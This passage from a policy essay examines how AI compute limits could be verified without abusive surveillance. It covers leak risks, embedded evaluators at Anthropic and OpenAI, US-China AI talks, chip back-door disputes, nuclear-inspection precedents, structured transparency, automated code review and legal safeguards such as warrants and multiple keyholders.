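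Poorer countries have little influence over these rules. The American licence rules exempt American companies, so a Malaysian university may have to wait for chips that an American company nearby can import at once. Malaysia could buy from China instead, and Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage others to build a supply chain without American involvement. An overseer would then know less about where the world's chips are.

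### When the monitoring system leaks

An overseer has to store what it collects, and other people will want it. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A month later the FBI confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the information police had requested under court orders.

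An AI inspectorate's files would be just as attractive. Companies used to publish much of what they knew about training, but they now keep even the amount of compute secret. According to Sastry and colleagues, only a few employees within a company may have access to some of what regulators want to know. Competitors would learn from a leak how much they had to invest to build a similar model. If the inspectorate also reviewed code, one successful attack could expose the methods of several leading companies at once and spread the knowledge the inspectorate was supposed to contain.

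Even monitoring only data centres creates this danger, though the damage depends on what the overseer collects. A list of sites and chip numbers would help a spy or a saboteur but would reveal little about how developers train models. Inspections that give only a yes-or-no answer would leave less to steal than copies of the training records. Remote controls add another risk, because a hacker who took over a chip-licensing system might be able to switch off computers in hospitals and banks without reading any data.

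Personal data would leak too if the overseer collected it. Copies of workloads could contain patients' medical records. Files on researchers would be worse, because they might hold interviews, travel histories, and details of debts and relationships. Hackers have already stolen files like these from the American government. In 2015 its personnel office disclosed the theft of records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had undergone background checks for government work, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Such a leak is harder to recover from than the leak of a training method, which a company can replace with a better one, because people cannot change their fingerprints or their pasts.

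## Who would do the watching, and how could they be held to limits?

An inspectorate's files could do harm if they leaked or if the people in charge misused them. Those people could work for the AI companies themselves, a national agency, a rival state or an international body.

| Overseer | What it would see | How it might abuse its position | Who accepts it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
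| AI companies | Everything on their own machines, nothing on anybody else's | Hide bad findings, or support rules that hurt smaller competitors | The American government and the largest American companies |
| National agency | Whatever the law lets it demand at home | Favour domestic firms, or pass data to the police and the army | The European Union, for general-purpose models on its market |
| Rival state | Satellite pictures, intercepted messages and any site the other side opens | Steal technology, or pick targets for an attack | The United States and China put up with each other's spying but have not agreed to inspections |
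| International body | What its members declare and let it visit | Serve its strongest members, or leak to one of them | Canada's prime minister wants international rules, and President Trump rejects them |

### Companies and the evaluators they invite

AI companies already know what runs on their own machines, and in September 2026 two of the largest American ones promised to let outsiders check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping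 into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes Trump praising AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

None of these promises caps compute, but evaluators need much the same access as inspectors enforcing a cap would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then and many risks depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would gain from a rule requiring embedded evaluators. Still, an inspector looking for forbidden training couldn't rely on testing a finished model either, because it does not show what else the company has trained.

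Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) examines these agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

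| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
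| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an evaluator who sees only material the company has selected has to trust the selection.

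The companies also choose their evaluators, and nobody has settled who should pay for the work in the long run. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would mean evaluators learn much less from them.

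Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Even a well-staffed team of examiners can fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. METR has less power than a bank supervisor because it can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to act on them.

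### Agencies with legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without developers' consent. It can demand documents from a developer, examine the model and its source code, appoint independent experts to help, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

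These powers are strong, but they cover only models that developers put on the European market. A company that trained a model in America and used it only there for its own research could stay outside them, and the Act exempts AI that serves only military or national security purposes. The Commission also has no register of chips that it could use to check what a developer declares.

National agencies can see more of what happens at home, but their government's interests may influence how they use their powers. The American remote-access rule is less strict with American companies than with foreign ones, and the people who wrote it want to slow China down. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. No Chinese official would take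 an American agency's word that American companies were obeying a treaty, and no American official would take a Chinese agency's word about Chinese companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

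Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Trump told a summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Xi called for more coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

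Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, for the Epoch Times, that Trump also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". That is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech, unless he meant rules that each country writes for itself. Bessent insisted in the same week that America must stay ahead in the AI race.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government would decide what to report. An unwritten promise about military decisions gives an inspector nothing to check. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty outlines a gradual route to an agreement, in which the two countries would first track chips at home, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and then jointly test ways to verify limits. So far they have agreed on a channel, but not on the notifications or the joint tests.

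### Two governments on one council

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge of enforcement for every country that joined, through an Executive Council that must decide unanimously. The two governments would appoint the head of the technical body, and either could veto the body's decisions. A training run large enough to need monitoring would require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. In an emergency, the head could change the legal thresholds alone, but only for 30 days.

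Unanimity protects each country against a false accusation by the other, but it also means that the council could confirm a violation only if the offender agreed. If the offender refused, the other country would have to rely on its own evidence and on the draft's provisions for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence, but it would be hard to force a nuclear power to comply.

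The council's members would find it easier to agree on procedures than on instruments, because each would suspect equipment from the other.

### China's complaint about back doors

A *back door* is a way into a device that its owner does not know about. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location, and that American experts had said Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. Its head of security, David Reber, argued that a secret control built for a government would eventually help hackers too.

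The worry about a back door was reasonable, although the regulator published no evidence of one and China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia, since it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. Foster's plan for chips that need a licence to run will probably strengthen that worry. The United States acted on a similar concern when it shut Huawei out of American telephone networks, mainly because of what the Chinese government might make the company do.

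The dispute matters for verification because a chip's signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. China cannot be sure that Nvidia never gave a copy of a chip's secret key to an American agency, which could then forge the chip's reports. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together to be confident that chips contain no back doors. One necessary step is checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems researchers still have to solve.

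Until then, rivals might rely on simpler instruments, such as power meters, which both sides can take apart and fully understand. Nobody can do that with a processor containing tens of billions of transistors. For the most sensitive checks, the UN's advisers also suggest neutral data centres that both sides would build and guard together.

### Nuclear inspectors as a model

If an international inspectorate did the watching, neither China nor the United States would have to admit the other's officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works within limits that would suit AI inspections. Its standard inspection agreement, written in the early 1970s, allows it to ask only for the minimum information it needs and requires it to protect commercial secrets. A country may also reject an individual inspector.

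IAEA inspectors are good at checking what a country has declared. In 1992 their analysis of samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They have a worse record of finding hidden work. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited the Iraqi nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without discovering that Iraq was running a weapons programme partly on the same site. An exiled opposition group, not the agency, publicly revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but only in countries that agree to it.

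Governments can use inspections as cover for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military through a United Nations mission that was searching Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had complained for years about spying. Any inspectorate that relies on equipment and experts from a few powerful countries runs this risk, and most AI experts work for companies in two countries.

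A government may also fear that a list of its sites will be used to choose targets. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the agency inspected. Members of the draft AI treaty, which explicitly allows attacks on rogue projects, would have the same fear about their data centres.

### Telling an overseer only what it needs to know

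*Structured transparency* means designing information flows so that an overseer learns the answer to an agreed question and little else. In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel explained the idea with the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything inside, including private things. With a sniffer dog, the officer can find out whether there is a bomb without opening the bag. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about it.

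Garfinkel argues that software can examine all of the data and pass on only what meets an agreed test. It can log every search, and auditors can measure how often it is wrong, which is difficult with one officer's hunches. Software would also not look up a former girlfriend, which NSA employees did often enough to have a name for it, LOVEINT.

Sometimes nobody needs to collect the data at all. Suppose that the same person has robbed three banks, and the police want to know which telephones were near all three. Traditionally they would obtain tens of thousands of people's records and look for a number that appears on every list. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that does this with *secure multiparty computation*, a family of methods for calculating a joint result from data that each party keeps secret. One way works like this:

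1. Each telephone company encrypts the numbers on its list with its own secret key.
2. The companies pass the lists around until each of them has encrypted every list.
3. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a number that was on all three lists now looks the same on all three.
4. The companies decrypt only the matching entries and give those to the police.

The police might receive two numbers instead of 60,000. Cloud providers could use the same method to find customers who stay under a limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of several companies. The providers would not have to show one another the rest of their customer lists. The method would fail if a customer used a different shell company for each provider.

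Garfinkel also describes *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could use one to show that it had applied an approved search procedure without publishing details that might help people evade it.

*Security without Dystopia*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, treats such techniques as building blocks and adds several others. An overseer could get a fixed number of queries, enough to investigate individual cases but not a whole population. Filters could block certain kinds of questions. Access could expire after a set time, and sensitive searches could require several people's keys. Drexler points to arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites but limited how often and in what way they could do so.

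Drexler also sketches a system for finding terrorists in which AI software reads detailed private data inside a secure boundary and reports only specific threats. Investigators could see more only if they had substantial evidence. This is much riskier than the telephone example, because a huge store of private data would exist and only the boundary would keep the government out of it. He acknowledges that such systems become harder to make reliable and trustworthy as they grow.

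Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show a green light if it met agreed criteria or a red one if it did not. The inspector would learn nothing about the weapon's design. The hard part was making a device that both sides could trust. The host feared that a machine built by the inspectors would record secrets, and the inspectors feared that a machine built by the host would always show green. The three parties never used the system.

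### An example: a program that reads a company's code

Suppose that a treaty forbids methods for training one model across many small clusters. The inspectors want to know whether an AI company's code contains such a method, and the company does not want them to read the code. A version of Scher's automated code review could work as follows:

1. The company and the inspectors agree on a written definition of the method and on a reviewing program. Each side keeps the program's hash, so that it would notice any change.
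2. They install the program on a computer that both have examined, in a room that both control.
3. The company loads its code, and the computer checks that this is the same code that ran on the company's chips.
4. The program returns a signed answer, either "nothing found" or "possible match". The computer then erases the code.
5. After a possible match, one inspector reads the suspicious passage at the company's office while an engineer explains it. An independent panel settles any disagreement.

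A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Weekly reviews would therefore reveal at most 52 bits a year, less than seven letters of ordinary computer text. If the reviewing program could write a page of comments instead, a dishonest version could copy out the company's best ideas.

Inspectors must not be free to choose their questions. If a secret setting has 1,000 possible values, an inspector can find it with ten yes-or-no questions, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining values (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Drexler therefore wants to limit both the kind and the number of queries.

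False alarms would be manageable. If 100 companies submitted code every week and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of the reviews, inspectors would have to read about one passage a week. Missed violations are a greater worry. Repeating the review would not help much, because a program that misses a disguised method once will probably miss it again. The company would also know the program, since it had approved it, and could rewrite its code until the program found nothing. To prevent this, the inspectors might prepare several reviewing programs, show the company only their hashes, and choose one at random. But then the company could not be sure what the program did without confirmation from a neutral expert or a zero-knowledge proof.

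A simple version could start now with a cooperative company. AI models can already read large amounts of code, and hashes and signatures are routine. The UN's advisers say the confidential computing built into recent chips already lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. They add that confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack by a state.

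The third step is the weak point against an uncooperative company or government, which could submit compliant code and run something else. Baker and colleagues list verifying what code a cluster actually ran as an open research problem, along with developing tests for code written to deceive the check. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the computer, but proving every step of a large model's work still takes far more computation than doing the work. The UN's advisers consulted experts about verification hardware for use between states, and the experts disagreed widely. The most optimistic thought it could be put into production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

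### What have legal limits achieved?

Technical limits need legal limits as well, because someone has to decide what the program checks for. Intelligence agencies have worked under most of the obvious legal limits for decades.

A **warrant** requires an official to convince a judge before a search. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but that understates its influence, because officials changed many applications after its staff raised questions. In 2013 its presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications in a three-month period had changed substantially. But the judges normally heard only the government's side. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 25 applications to monitor Americans and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one. A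 company that knows about an inspection can send a lawyer to argue against it, so warrants should work better for inspections of data centres than for secret surveillance of researchers.

Legally limiting surveillance to a narrow purpose would guard against mission creep only if the wording were precise. The Patriot Act let the FBI demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court accepted that nearly all Americans' calling records were relevant, and another federal court rejected this reading only in 2015, after the collection of these records had become public. A law on AI could use physical quantities, such as a number of chips or FLOP, which are harder to reinterpret. It could also forbid tax inspectors and the police from using the records.

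Expiry dates have a mixed record of limiting surveillance. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, when the relevant part of the Patriot Act was due to expire, and it might not have acted without that deadline. But surveillance under Section 702 has continued since that section lapsed. An expiry clause for AI monitoring should therefore end the collection and specify what happens to the files.

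**Independent auditors** need access to the agencies they oversee and protection from dismissal. The American oversight board reviewed the telephone programme only after Snowden revealed it, and had one member left in 2026 after President Trump removed its three Democrats. Auditors who rely on an agency to report its own failures will learn about them late. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept people's data for years. MI5 had known about serious problems well before it reported them to its overseers in 2019.

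Requiring **several keyholders** to approve a sensitive action can make abuse much less likely. Suppose that any three of five officials must agree before anyone can read the contents of a workload, and that each has a 10 percent chance of going along with an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

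compared with 10 percent for a single official. The calculation is worthless if one person can appoint and dismiss all five, so keyholders would be safer if courts, opposition parties or other countries chose some of them. The number of keys should also depend on the action. One key might be enough to count chips, because a rule that everyone must agree lets a violator block the count. Reading private data or switching off a data centre should take more. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through verification devices.

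A **right of appeal** helps only people who know that an overseer has acted against them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they could not prove that the government had monitored them. A company would know if it had lost its licence or been fined, but a patient whose records were in an inspected workload would face the same problem as those challengers, as would a researcher whose messages an intelligence agency had read.

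### Could the people in charge remove the limits?

A government that controlled the code-reviewing program could order a new version that copied everything. It could also change the law, dismiss the auditors and collect all the keys. This objection is strong because the surveillance system would already have access to the data, which is what makes it useful.

In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They used functions that the manufacturer had built into the switches for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the safeguard, which was additional software that would have managed the taps and kept a record of them.

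The safest way to limit an overseer is not to build the more intrusive monitoring tools, because limits that come from how a system is built are much harder to remove than others. A power meter cannot read code, whatever its owner orders, and a register of chips contains no messages. A government that wanted messages would have to install new equipment in every data centre, which would take time and involve many people who might object or make the plan public. If telephone companies or cloud providers compare encrypted lists and keep their own records, a new ruler does not inherit a central store of data.

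When software enforces the limits, outsiders can at least use hashes and signatures to detect changes to it, but this helps only if they can act on what they find. In a jointly guarded facility, Chinese inspectors who found that the Americans had altered the reviewing program could stop the inspection and withdraw their cooperation. A purely national system has no such check, so citizens would depend on courts, journalists and employees willing to speak out.

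Garfinkel is right that automating surveillance would reduce the risk of staff spying on former partners, but it would also leave fewer people who could refuse an order or tell a newspaper about an illegal programme, as Snowden did. A government that wanted to misuse an automated inspectorate would therefore have fewer people to persuade.
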